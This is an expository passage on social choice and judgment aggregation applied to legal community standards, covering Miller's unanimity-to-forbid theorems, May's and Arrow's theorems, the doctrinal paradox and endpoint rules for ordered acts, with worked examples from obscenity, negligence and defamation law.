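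The town's quota of 751 fails this test. Suppose the town divides each route into two, one for even dates and one for odd dates. There are now eight acts, so the quota must be above 87.5%. If 800 residents object to a route on every date, the town forbids it under the first list but permits it on all dates under the second.

Miller proves that only unanimity-to-forbid satisfies replication invariance and the other four axioms. Each time we copy the list, the number of acts each person permits doubles. After ten doublings, even someone who started with one permitted act permits 1,024, so Miller's theorem applies to a community of 1,000. The community must then forbid only what everyone forbids, and replication invariance extends this result to the original list.

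This proof assumes that the rule satisfies the axioms for every possible profile on the longer list, including those in which people judge a copy differently from its original. This assumption is reasonable for lorry routes, since a resident might object to lorries only on odd dates, but less reasonable when a copy differs from its original only by a spot of paint that nobody cares about. If everyone always judges the copies like the originals, copying the list adds no new opinions, and a quota of 751 still cannot forbid every act on the list, whether there are four or eight.

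### When a standard must also forbid something

The second derivation adds the opposite restriction, that neither a person nor the community may permit everything. No rule then satisfies the four axioms if there are at least two people and more acts than people.

Let Ann forbid only affairs, Ben only gambling and Cara only pornography.

1. Nobody forbids spanking, so by unanimity and responsiveness the community permits it.
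2. If any two of the other three acts trade names, two people have in effect exchanged standards. Affairs, gambling and pornography therefore have the same verdict.
3. The community has to forbid something, so it forbids all three.

Now suppose everyone becomes stricter, so that Ann permits only gambling, Ben only pornography and Cara only affairs. All three forbid spanking, so the community forbids it. The other three acts must again get the same verdict, and since the community has to permit something, it permits them all. This violates responsiveness, because the community has stopped forbidding affairs, gambling and pornography even though everyone became stricter. Therefore, no rule can satisfy all four axioms.

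The argument works for any group of two or more people. In the first profile, each person forbids only one act, different from everyone else's. In the second, each person permits only the act that the next person forbade in the first profile, and the last person permits only the act that the first person forbade. If there are exactly as many acts as people, the first profile alone gives a contradiction, because all the acts must have the same verdict, but the community may neither forbid them all nor permit them all.

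A rule that satisfies all four axioms may exist when there are fewer acts than people. For example, if three people judge two acts and each must forbid one and permit the other, majority rule satisfies the axioms and always forbids exactly one act.

Miller's thesis does not contain this result, because it lets people and communities permit everything. The argument that nobody has to be offended by anything is a good reason to allow this in obscenity law, where a community without any objections is merely very tolerant. The argument is weaker in negligence law, to which Miller also applies the model. If no conduct counted as careless, nobody could win compensation for an injury caused by someone else's carelessness.

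In practice, a court could probably escape this impossibility. Unanimity-to-forbid both forbids something and permits something as long as there is one act that everyone condemns, and nearly everyone would condemn driving blindfolded through a crowd. The rule fails only in a community whose members have no objection in common, just as majority rule fails only when a majority condemns everything.

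The four combinations of restrictions have very different consequences when there are many acts:

| What the model excludes | Rules that satisfy the four axioms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Every quota rule, including majority |
| Forbidding everything | Unanimity-to-forbid, with rare exceptions |
| Permitting everything | Forbid what anyone forbids, with rare exceptions |
| Both | None |

Swapping "permit" and "forbid" throughout the proof of Miller's theorem gives the third line. The axioms stay the same, but the result changes from the most tolerant quota rule to the strictest. Anyone who uses Miller's theorem to defend unanimity-to-forbid therefore has to explain why forbidding everything is worse for a community than permitting everything. This is easy to explain for speech, but for dangerous conduct both outcomes are unacceptable.

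### Independence instead of responsiveness

Since responsiveness does so much in these proofs, someone might hope to escape the result by giving it up. Miller's second theorem shows that this does not help if independence takes its place. Unanimity-to-forbid is the only rule that satisfies unanimity, anonymity, neutrality between acts and independence. For a single issue, the proof is short:

1. By independence, the verdict on an act depends only on who forbids it. By neutrality, this dependence is the same for every act, and by anonymity only the number of objectors matters. There is therefore a set Q of numbers between 0 and n such that the community forbids an act exactly when its number of objectors is in Q.
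2. Take any number x smaller than n, and a profile in which every act has exactly x objectors. If x were in Q, the community would forbid everything. So Q contains no number smaller than n.
3. If everyone holds the same standard and it forbids at least one act, the community must adopt it by the unanimity axiom. So n is in Q.

The only number in Q is n, so the community forbids an act exactly when everyone does. At the start, Q could have been any set of numbers, including one under which the community forbids an act with 400 objectors but permits one with 500. The proof rules out such sets without assuming responsiveness, which follows from the other axioms.

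Miller states the theorem without a condition on the number of acts, but the second step needs at least as many acts as people. That step gives every act exactly n − 1 objectors, so only one person permits each act. With fewer acts than people, someone would permit nothing, which is not allowed. A quota of n − 1 then also satisfies all the axioms in the theorem. For example, when three people judge two acts, majority rule (a quota of two) can never forbid both. The condition makes no difference to Miller's application, in which W contains every possible work.

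Miller credits Monjardet (1990), in *Arrowian characterizations of latticial federation consensus functions*, and Nehring and Puppe with proving earlier that unanimity-to-forbid is the only rule that satisfies unanimity, anonymity, neutrality between acts and monotone independence. Monotone independence combines responsiveness and independence. Miller showed that dropping responsiveness alone leaves the result the same, and dropping independence alone changes it only when people permit very few acts. In a third theorem, Miller derives unanimity-to-forbid from other axioms when the questions are logically linked.

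The difference between the two theorems matters to someone who rejects responsiveness on the grounds that judgements carry information. If an inspector fails fewer kitchens, a city may have better grounds for closing the ones she still fails, but only because it considers her verdicts on the other kitchens. Independence also rules this out. Anyone who wants to keep unanimity, anonymity and neutrality between acts, and to forbid some acts that not everyone forbids, therefore has to give up both responsiveness and independence, as the semi-majority rule does. The alternative is to change the model. Miller finds, for instance, that a form of majority rule becomes possible when the acts are placed on a line.

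## Ties, cycles and logically linked questions

Majority rule fails in Miller's model because it can forbid every act even when each person permits at least one. Other collective decisions have their own constraints: a committee may need exactly one winner, a ranking must not be circular, and a court's verdict must follow from its findings. Majority voting can violate these constraints too, even when every voter respects them. A single yes-or-no question has no such constraint, and the best-known theorem for this case favours majority rule.

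### May's theorem

May considered a group that chooses between two alternatives, x and y. Each person votes 1 for x, −1 for y or 0 if indifferent. The group's result is also 1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie. May proved that simple majority decision is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- Decisiveness: every list of votes has exactly one of the three results.
- Anonymity: if people exchange votes, the result stays the same.
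- Neutrality: if every vote changes sign, the result changes sign.
- Positive responsiveness: if x is winning or tied and one person moves towards x, then x wins.

By anonymity, only the number of votes of each kind matters. The rest of the proof has three steps.

1. Suppose x and y have equally many votes. If every vote changes sign, the numbers are the same as before, so the result must stay the same. By neutrality it must also change sign. Only 0 satisfies both requirements, so the result is a tie.
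2. Suppose x leads by one vote. If one of its supporters were indifferent, the votes would be equal and the result a tie. By positive responsiveness, that person's vote for x makes x win. The same argument extends the result from a lead of one to a lead of two, and so on.
3. Suppose y leads. If every vote changes sign, x leads and wins by step 2. By neutrality, y wins the original vote.

Miller also assumes anonymity, a form of neutrality and a form of responsiveness, yet arrives at unanimity-to-forbid. Suppose three people judge a single act, and set aside the rule that nobody may forbid everything. Miller's four axioms then allow three rules, which forbid the act if at least one person objects, if at least two object, or if all three object. Miller's neutrality is between acts, so it excludes none of these rules when there is only one act. May's neutrality is between verdicts, and it selects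 the quota of two, because a quota of one favours forbidding and a quota of three favours permitting. Miller instead adds more acts and requires the community to permit at least one. With three or more acts, only the quota of three meets this requirement.

The same happens in any group with an odd number of people. Both theorems start from the quota rules, but May's neutrality condition leaves only the middle quota, while Miller's restriction leaves only the highest.

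May's theorem also depends on the strength of positive responsiveness. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a version for strict preferences with a weaker condition, under which extra support never harms an alternative. Many more rules then qualify, each with a fixed quota above one half. An alternative wins if its votes reach the quota, and otherwise the two alternatives tie. With 100 voters and a quota of 67, for example, a vote of 60 to 40 is a tie. Unlike the two-thirds rule in Hansen's example, this rule is neutral, because neither alternative is the default.

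### When the votes are equal

May's theorem allows the group to declare a tie, but many groups have to choose. Suppose Ann and Ben are planning a holiday together, and Ann prefers the beach but Ben prefers the mountains.

1. Suppose the rule chooses the beach. If the two destinations trade names, Ann prefers the mountains and Ben the beach. By neutrality, the rule must now choose the mountains.
2. The new profile is also what we get if Ann and Ben exchange preferences. By anonymity, the rule must still choose the beach.

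The same contradiction arises if the rule chooses the mountains at first. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) uses a profile like this one to show that no rule for two people and two options can be both anonymous and neutral and always choose a single winner. Miller's proof uses the same kind of exchange, but only to show that two acts must get the same verdict. A community can permit both acts, whereas Ann and Ben can't spend the same week in both places.

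The economist Hervé Moulin found exactly when this conflict arises. Ozkes and Sanver (2020) report his result in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*. When n people rank m options, an anonymous and neutral rule that always picks a single winner exists if and only if m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, where divisors may be repeated. Three people therefore have such a rule for two, four or five options, but not for three or six.

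For a town of 1,000 people, such a rule exists with three options but with no other number above one. Every other whole number above one is a sum of twos and fives, both of which divide 1,000. Even with three options, the rule must sometimes make a bad choice. Suppose half the town ranks the options x, y, z and the other half ranks them y, x, z. Swapping the names of x and y just swaps the two halves' rankings, so neither can be the only winner, and the rule must choose z, which everyone ranks last.

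To avoid such results, we can also require that the rule never choose an option when everyone prefers another. Moulin's condition then becomes stricter and requires that n have no prime divisor less than or equal to m. No town of 1,000 can satisfy it, because 1,000 is even. A town of 1,001 can satisfy it for up to six options, since 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13.

This does not make the larger town noticeably fairer, because exact ties are uncommon in large groups. If 1,000 people chose between two options by tossing coins, they would split equally about 2.5% of the time, while four people would do so 37.5% of the time. The conflict therefore matters most for small panels and committees.

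A group can also limit the size of its ties. Ozkes and Sanver describe a procedure that keeps only the options with the most first places, deletes the others from everyone's ranking and counts again, until no more drop out. The remaining options all have the same number of first places, so the number of options left divides the number of people, n. Six people ranking five options may therefore get a tie between two or three, but never between four or five. Ozkes and Sanver also prove that every anonymous, neutral and efficient rule must sometimes produce ties of every size that this procedure allows.

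### Breaking a tie

One way to break a tie is to fix an order of the options in advance and choose the tied option that comes first. Another is to let a particular person decide. *Breaking ties in collective decision-making* notes that the first method violates neutrality and the second violates anonymity. These violations can be small. A court that permits an act when the community is evenly divided favours permission only in that case, whereas unanimity-to-forbid favours it much more strongly.

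Xia shows that, for a wide range of elections, any anonymous and neutral rule that produces ties has a tie-break that preserves anonymity and neutrality in every profile where any tie-break could.

If Ann and Ben toss a coin, each person and each destination has the same chance, but the result depends on something other than their preferences. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys 2026) proves more generally that if exchanging two tied candidates leaves all the data unchanged, a rule must either leave the tie or use outside information, such as a coin toss or alphabetical order. Breaking a tie this way is harmless for a holiday, but it would be hard to justify to a bookseller whose conviction depended on a coin toss.

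Estimates raise the same problem, because an even number of experts may produce two middle values instead of one median. Dietrich and List consider choosing the lower value, accepting the whole interval between the two, or choosing at random. The first option is not neutral, the second does not give a single answer, and the third does not depend on the experts alone.

### Condorcet cycles

With three options, majority voting can fail even though no vote is tied. Suppose a town wants its penalties to reflect how bad its residents think various acts are, and Ann, Ben and Cara rank three acts as follows:

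| | Worst | Second | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Affair | Gambling | Pornography |
| Ben | Gambling | Pornography | Affair |
| Cara | Pornography | Affair | Gambling |

Ann and Cara think affairs are worse than gambling. Ann and Ben think gambling is worse than pornography. Ben and Cara think pornography is worse than affairs. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a cycle, so the town cannot say which act deserves the heaviest penalty. Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

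Feys observes that a fair rule must rank the three acts in such a profile as equally bad, even though a majority considers one act in any pair worse than the other. Because the profile is symmetric, relabelling affairs as gambling, gambling as pornography and pornography as affairs produces the same three rankings, held by different people. An anonymous and neutral rule therefore cannot rank any of the acts as worse than another.

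May's conditions do not settle what to do with three or more options. Many rules satisfy them, including rules that give points for each place in a ranking. But these rules have a defect, which Horan and colleagues illustrate with seven voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | y, x, z |
| 2 | x, z, y |
| 1 | x, y, z |
| 1 | z, y, x |

If a first place earns two points and a second place one, x wins with nine points against eight for y and four for z. But if z is removed, y beats x by four votes to three, so the winner depends on whether a losing option is included.

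Horan and colleagues therefore add the condition that removing losing options must not change the result. They consider cases where people rank the options without ties and one option beats each of the others in a majority vote. They prove that the only rule satisfying all the conditions in these cases chooses that option, and that no rule can satisfy them if the set of cases is more than slightly larger. May's case for majority rule thus extends to many options only when one of them beats all the others. When none does, a lottery can again produce a winner, and some researchers propose a refined version, called maximal lotteries, for training AI systems.

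### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked for more than a winner. In his problem, a rule has to turn people's rankings into a ranking for society. A ranking may contain ties, but it must be complete, so that it compares any two options, and transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Arrow's theorem states that with at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no rule satisfies all four of the following conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* describes in similar terms:

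- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a complete and transitive ranking for every possible profile of such rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences society always adopts.

A standard proof centres on a Condorcet cycle. A coalition is decisive if society strictly prefers one option to another whenever every member of the coalition does.

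1. Suppose a coalition gets its way on x over y when everyone else prefers y to x. Let its members rank x, y, z, and let everyone else put y above both x and z. Society prefers x to y by assumption and y to z by weak Pareto, so it prefers x to z. We did not specify how the others rank x and z, so by independence the coalition always gets its way on x over z. Similar steps cover every other pair, and the coalition is decisive.
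2. Split a decisive coalition into two parts, A and B. Let A rank x, y, z, let B rank z, x, y, and let everyone else rank y, z, x. Society prefers x to y, because A and B both do. If society also prefers x to z, A has got its way against everyone else. If not, z is at least as good as x, so society prefers z to y, and B has got its way against everyone else. By step 1, A or B is decisive.
3. By weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive. Repeated splitting produces a smaller decisive coalition each time, and finally a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

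Arrow's theorem does not apply to Miller's model, because a standard doesn't rank acts. Verdicts of "permitted" and "forbidden" on three acts cannot form a cycle. Unanimity-to-forbid can therefore satisfy independence and respect unanimous judgements without a dictator. But a town that wants to know which acts are worse than others also has to deal with Arrow's theorem.

### The doctrinal paradox

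The three comparisons in a cycle are logically linked, because the answers to two of them can determine the third. Questions in court are often linked too. Kornhauser and Sager discovered that these links can lead a panel of judges to inconsistent conclusions, a problem now called the doctrinal paradox. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) explains it with a claim for breach of contract. The plaintiff should win if and only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it.

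| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Should the plaintiff win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly to their own findings. A majority accepts each of the two points the plaintiff has to prove, so the plaintiff wins if the court votes on those points and derives the verdict from them. But if the court votes directly on the verdict, the defendant wins.

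List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, a paper that appeared in print in 2002, proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose at least two people judge two propositions and their conjunction ("both are true"). No rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- It gives a result for every profile of complete and consistent judgements.
- The result is itself complete and consistent.
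- The rule is anonymous.
- The rule is systematic, which combines neutrality with independence.

The contract case contains the proof for three judges. "There was a contract", "the defendant broke it" and "the plaintiff should lose" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the court rejects them, completeness requires it to accept their negations, so it finds that there was no contract and no breach but that the plaintiff should win, which is also inconsistent.

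For a larger odd number of judges, we can add pairs in which one judge accepts everything and the other rejects everything. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so their support stays equal. If the number of judges is even, and half affirm the contract while half deny it, the court must accept both answers or neither, which is the same problem as in the holiday example.

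Systematicity is the most doubtful of these conditions because it applies to a proposition and its negation alike, and so requires neutrality between verdicts. Unanimity-to-forbid violates this neutrality. So does a court that puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff, since it deliberately treats "the plaintiff should win" and "the plaintiff should lose" differently. The theorem is therefore less of a problem for courts than it first appears, but for any group that wants to treat the two answers equally, it rules out other methods as well as majority rule. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004), a later paper with the same main title, compares the theorem with earlier results about preferences.

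### Obscenity as two findings

Miller's third theorem applies to rules that may treat the two verdicts differently. It concerns the two questions that *Miller v. California* leaves to community standards, whether a work is prurient and whether it is patently offensive. Suppose each person has a set of works for each question and considers a work obscene if it is in both sets, and the community's three sets must be related in the same way. Suppose also that each community set depends only on people's answers to the same question, a condition Miller calls issue-independence. Miller proves that the only rule that also satisfies unanimity and anonymity requires unanimity on all three questions.

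1. Issue-independence gives one function for each question. Miller first shows, with the help of the unanimity axiom, that all three must be the same function g. If x and y are lists with one set for each person, and x ∩ y is the list of each person's overlap, then g(x) ∩ g(y) = g(x ∩ y).
2. Take any list x, and let everyone pass their set to the next person, which gives a list x′. By anonymity, g(x′) = g(x). So g(x) = g(x) ∩ g(x′) = g(x ∩ x′).
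3. Keep passing the sets round until everyone has held every set. Each person's overlap is then I, the set of works on which everyone agrees. So g(x) = g(I, …, I), which is I by the unanimity axiom.

This theorem assumes no form of responsiveness or neutrality. Its proof also does not use the ban on forbidding everything, on which Miller's main theorem depends. Someone who rejects that ban as unrealistic can therefore accept majority rule for a single standard of obscenity but not for three linked ones.

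The weak point is issue-independence. A court can find out whether a majority considers a work prurient and whether a majority considers it offensive, then combine the answers without asking separately whether the community considers it obscene. Miller notes that the Supreme Court's opinions could refer either to one community standard of obscenity or to two standards, one for each element. On the second reading, the community's view of obscenity itself is irrelevant, and the third theorem does not apply.

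The result also depends on joining the findings with "and". Suppose a law banned works that are either obscene or cruel. Ann considers a film obscene but not cruel, and Ben considers it cruel but not obscene. They agree that the law bans it, but not on which ground. A rule requiring unanimity on every question would therefore ban the film while finding it neither obscene nor cruel. If unions replace overlaps, Miller's proof leads to the opposite rule, under which one person's judgement is enough to establish either ground, and so the ban. No suitable rule exists for a legal code that combines the same findings with "and" for one offence and "or" for another.

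### A verdict that no judge supports

In premise-based voting, judges vote on each premise and the verdict is derived from those votes. This always gives a consistent result, but with three or more premises the verdict can be one that every judge rejects. Suppose a negligence claim succeeds only if the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury.

| | Duty? | Breach? | Causation? | Should the claim succeed? |
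|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

A majority accepts each premise, so under premise-based voting the defendant has to pay, although all three judges would dismiss the claim. The court's judgements are consistent, but they violate act-by-act unanimity. This cannot happen with two premises, because any two majorities share at least one judge, who accepts both premises and therefore the claim.

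Mongin's argument about spurious unanimity supports premise-based voting here, because the judges agree on the verdict for three different reasons, and two of the three judges reject each reason. That may be enough to justify the result if the court has to explain its decision to later courts. The result is harder to justify to the defendant, who can point out that no judge was persuaded of the whole claim. The objection is stronger in a criminal trial, where conviction is supposed to require more than a narrow majority on each element.

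Raising the quota for accepting each premise removes the problem. If every judge would dismiss the claim, each rejects at least one premise. The arithmetic is then the same as for the lorry routes, with rejected premises in place of permitted routes. With n judges and k premises, the quota must be above n(1 − 1/k). With three judges, all three would have to accept each part of the negligence claim.

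### Questions with many possible answers

Dietrich and List (2026) extend the problem to questions with more than two possible answers. In their example, three experts estimate a country's productivity (output per worker), its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP). By definition, GDP is productivity multiplied by the number of workers.

| | Productivity (euros per worker) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billions of euros) |
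|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but the combined figures are not. The median productivity and workforce imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. The averages imply 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is 3,016 billion. The doctrinal paradox therefore arises with numerical estimates too, so forcing people to answer yes or no is not its cause.

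Dietrich and List prove that no rule for such problems can satisfy six conditions:

- Universality: the rule accepts every profile of consistent answers.
- Collective rationality: the group's answers are consistent.
- Anonymity: the rule treats people equally.
- Pairwise neutrality: if people split into two camps with different sets of answers and one camp prevails, it would still prevail if the camps exchanged answers.
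- Issuewise independence: the group's answer to a question depends only on people's answers to that question.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: the group's answers do not change if someone adopts them as their own.

The theorem applies whenever three or more possible answers are inconsistent together, but any smaller selection of them is consistent. For example, productivity of 106,000 euros per worker, a workforce of 26 million and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros cannot all be correct, although any two of these figures could be.

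Dietrich and List find the first four conditions hard to give up. Issuewise independence is more open to dispute, because an estimate of productivity is surely relevant to GDP. They defend it, like reinforcement monotonicity, because a rule without it sometimes rewards dishonesty. In the contract case, for example, the plaintiff wins under premise-based voting, although Judge 1 thinks the plaintiff should lose. If Judge 1 falsely denies that there was a contract, a majority denies it and the plaintiff loses. How much this matters depends on whether the judges know one another's views and care more about the verdict than about giving truthful reasons.

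Inconsistency is also less likely where Condorcet's argument for large groups applies. Dietrich and List show that the medians then approach the true values, which are consistent with one another. This result is somewhat reassuring for a panel of economists, but it doesn't help a community whose standards are subjective.

### Ways to stay consistent

Premise-based voting works best when something outside the vote determines which questions are premises. Contract law does this for the judges, but the economists can treat any two of the quantities in the GDP equation as premises and calculate the third. If they take the medians for productivity and workers, GDP is 2,756 billion euros. If they take the medians for workers and GDP, productivity is about 111,500 euros instead of 106,000. If they take the medians for productivity and GDP, there are about 27.4 million workers instead of 26 million.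 Whoever chooses the premises can therefore influence the result.

Distance-based rules do not need premises. They consider every consistent set of answers and choose the one with the smallest total distance from what people think. In the contract case, we can measure distance by the number of questions on which two sets of answers differ:

| Contract, breach, plaintiff wins | Distance from Judges 1, 2 and 3 | Total |
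|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 2, 2, 0 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2, 0, 2 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 1, 1, 3 | 5 |

The result is a three-way tie, and one of the tied answers favours the plaintiff. In the negligence case, each judge's own set of answers has a total distance of 4, while accepting the whole claim has a total of 6. The court must still break a tie over the reasons, but it dismisses the claim, as every judge wants. Unlike premise-based voting, the distance-based rule thus preserves unanimity here. However, it violates independence and requires someone to define distance. The economists would have to decide how many euros of productivity count as much as a million workers.

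A supermajority requirement avoids contradictions by leaving some questions open. In the contract case, the court could accept a proposition only if more than two thirds of the judges accept it. Every judge rejects at least one of "there was a contract", "the defendant broke it" and "the plaintiff should lose", so the three can never all reach the quota. With three judges the quota means unanimity, and the court makes no finding on any of the questions.

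A larger court may still fail to reach a verdict that its findings imply. Suppose a court of ten judges needs seven votes for any finding or verdict. Seven judges affirm the contract and seven affirm the breach, but only four affirm both and want the plaintiff to win. The court finds a contract and a breach, but neither side has enough votes for a verdict. If the law says that the defendant wins by default, the decision contradicts the findings. Only a unanimity requirement prevents this for every profile of judgements, which is why Miller's third theorem allows no lower quota.

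Majority voting can also work if people disagree in an orderly way. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that majorities are consistent if people can stand in a line so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, and that person's answers are consistent. The three judges in the contract case cannot line up this way because each is alone on one question, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line. If Judge 2 had also found no breach, they could stand in the order 2, 1, 3, and the majority would agree with Judge 1 that there was a contract, that the defendant did not break it, and that the plaintiff should lose.

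## Ways out: ordered conduct, severity thresholds and consent

Majority voting on linked questions works when the people can be arranged in a suitable order. Ordering the acts also helps, because it limits the standards that people can hold. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Miller assumes that acts lie on a line, as driving speeds and political positions do, and that each person permits one unbroken range with a limit at both ends. Someone who considers 30 and 50 km/h reasonable must then accept 40.

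Miller also replaces neutrality between acts with weak neutrality, so a rule may use the order of the acts but not the distances between them.

### Endpoint rules

Let person i permit the acts between a lower limit aᵢ and an upper limit bᵢ. An endpoint rule has two whole numbers, p and q, each at least 1. The community's range runs from the p-th lowest of the lower limits to the q-th highest of the upper limits:

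f^(p,q)(S) = {x : aᵢ < x for at least p people, and bᵢ > x for at least q people}.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara judge speeds on a village street, in tens of km/h. Ann's range is (2, 4), Ben's is (3, 6) and Cara's is (1, 5). The lower limits in ascending order are 1, 2 and 3, and the upper limits in descending order are 6, 5 and 4.

| Rule | Lower limit | Upper limit | Community's range |
|---|---|---|---|
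| p = 1, q = 1 (maximal rule) | lowest | highest | (1, 6) |
| p = 1, q = 3 | lowest | third highest | (1, 4) |
| p = 2, q = 2 (median rule) | second lowest | second highest | (2, 5) |

An endpoint rule amounts to two quota rules, one for each direction. The community considers a speed too fast if at least n − q + 1 people do, and too slow if at least n − p + 1 people do. With n = 3, p = 1 and q = 3, a speed is too fast if one person thinks so but too slow only if all three do, which may suit a street where children play.

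The numbers must satisfy p + q ≤ n + 1, so that the two quotas add up to at least n + 1. Since nobody thinks the same speed is both too slow and too fast, no speed can then meet both quotas, and some speeds always remain permitted. If p + q is larger, the rule can fail. Suppose the ranges are (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), with p = 2 and q = 3. The second-lowest lower limit is 3 and the third-highest upper limit is 2, so the community's lower limit would be above its upper limit.

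Voting on each speed separately would also fail in this example, because at least two of the three people condemn each speed. The median rule returns (3, 4). In general, it sets both p and q to (n + 1)/2, rounded down.

Voting on each act can also leave a gap in what is accepted. Suppose political positions are placed on a scale from left to right, and three people accept the ranges (1, 6), (2, 3) and (4, 5). A majority accepts the positions between 2 and 3 and those between 4 and 5, but only the first person accepts those from 3 to 4. The community would then tolerate people on either side of the centre and condemn those in it. The median rule takes the second-lowest lower limit, 2, and the second-highest upper limit, 5, which gives the unbroken range (2, 5).

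The drawback is that the community now permits position 3.5, which two of the three people condemn. But one of them thinks it is too far to the right and the other thinks it is too far to the left, so neither objection has a majority.

### Condemned from both sides

Miller developed these rules with defamation in mind. Suppose a newspaper falsely attributes a political view to a man, and he sues for the damage to his reputation. Each of the 12 jurors, who represent the whole community here, has in mind a range of views that a respectable person might hold. All 12 think the view disreputable, but six consider it too far left and six too far right.

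A court that counted condemnations would find for the plaintiff. Under the median rule, p and q are both 6, so he needs seven jurors to make the same complaint, and he loses. He would win if the jurors split seven to five.

Under Miller's rules, the claim therefore fails if enough people think that some view to the left of the statement would be respectable, and enough people think the same of some view to its right. The people counted for each condition need not have the same view in mind. Miller compares this to premise-based voting, with the two conditions as the premises.

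The result seems to conflict with an earlier proof that any responsive rule satisfying the unanimity axiom must forbid whatever everyone forbids. That proof used a standard that permits exactly what at least one person permits. If two people's ranges are (1, 2) and (3, 4), that standard has a gap between 2 and 3, so nobody in this model can hold it and the proof fails here.

Endpoint rules still respect every unanimous condemnation when p + q = n + 1. Under such a rule, a permitted act needs p people who do not think it too low and q who do not think it too high. Since there are only n people, at least one person belongs to both groups and accepts the act. The median rule meets this condition when n is odd but misses it by one when n is even, as with the 12 jurors.

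The jurors' agreement is a case of what Mongin calls spurious unanimity, since each half rejects the other half's reason. But the plaintiff can reasonably reply that the law is supposed to protect his reputation, which has suffered if all 12 people think less of him, whatever their reasons. Miller answers that if opposite complaints could be added together, every political statement might turn out to be defamatory, and society could not function. That is a reason to reject simple counting as a general rule, but this plaintiff's loss is still real. Miller also points out that a court sees only the case before it, so nobody may notice that its verdicts on similar statements would be incoherent.

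Without the line, defamation law has the same difficulty as obscenity law. Miller and Perry, in *A Group's a Group, No Matter How Small*, conclude that a statement should count as defamatory only when everyone in the relevant community considers it so. They find this plausible only for a small group, and recommend that courts ask what a small group thinks.

### Why only endpoint rules qualify

Miller proves that every endpoint rule meets four axioms, and that no other rule meets them all: anonymity, responsiveness, weak neutrality and continuity. Continuity means that small changes in people's ranges cause only small changes in the community's range. These four axioms imply unanimity, because every endpoint rule returns the shared range when everyone has the same one.

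1. The community's lower limit must be some person's lower limit. If it were not, we could stretch the line so that this point moved up while everyone's lower limit stayed where it was and nobody's upper limit fell. Everyone would be at least as tolerant as before. By weak neutrality the community's lower limit would move up with the point, so the community would have become stricter in that direction, which violates responsiveness.
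2. The community's lower limit depends only on people's lower limits. Suppose everyone's upper limit changes gradually. By continuity, the community's lower limit cannot jump. By step 1 it can only take one of a few fixed values, so it does not move at all.
3. By anonymity and weak neutrality, only the order of the lower limits matters, so the community always adopts the one in the same position, the p-th lowest.
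4. The same argument gives the q-th highest upper limit. The community's range is never empty, so p + q ≤ n + 1.

Continuity excludes rules that switch method abruptly. One such rule uses the maximal rule when every two people's ranges overlap and the median rule otherwise. If Ann's range on the village street were 20 to 31 km/h, it would just overlap with Ben's, which starts at 30, and the community would permit 10 to 60. If Ann lowered her upper limit to 30, the overlap would disappear and the community would permit only 20 to 50. A driver doing 55 could then become liable because Ann had lowered her limit by 1 km/h.

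Miller adds that under strong neutrality, which treats both directions alike, p must equal q. This suits political speech, where a court should not favour the left or the right.

### Exaggerating to move the limit

Averaging, the obvious alternative to an endpoint rule, lets people shift the result towards their own view by misreporting their limits. On the village street, the lower limits average 20 km/h and the upper limits average 50, the same as under the median rule. Ann considers anything above 40 unreasonable, but if she reports a limit of 25, the community's upper limit falls to (25 + 60 + 50)/3 = 45. Ben can restore it to 50 by reporting 75 instead of 60. Under the median rule, Ann's false report changes nothing, because the second-highest limit is still 50. She could change the result only by reporting a limit above 50, which would move it further from the one she wants.

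A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their range. Whether someone gains depends on their preferences, and Miller assumes that each person likes their own range best and never prefers a more distant range to one in between. A range is in between two others if its lower limit lies between their lower limits and its upper limit lies between their upper limits. Under this assumption, a rule is anonymous, strategyproof and translation equivariant if and only if it is an endpoint rule. Translation equivariance requires that if everyone's range moves by the same amount, the community's range also moves by that amount. Averaging satisfies this requirement, so only strategyproofness excludes it.

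If we drop translation equivariance, rules with fixed ballots also qualify. Suppose the village adds two fixed ballots, each for 30 to 45 km/h, to those of Ann, Ben and Cara, and takes the medians of the five lower limits and the five upper limits. The lower limits are 10, 20, 30, 30 and 30, and the upper limits are 40, 45, 45, 50 and 60, so the community's range is 30 to 45 km/h. Nobody can gain by lying, and the rule treats the three residents alike, but whoever wrote the fixed ballots has a large influence on the result.

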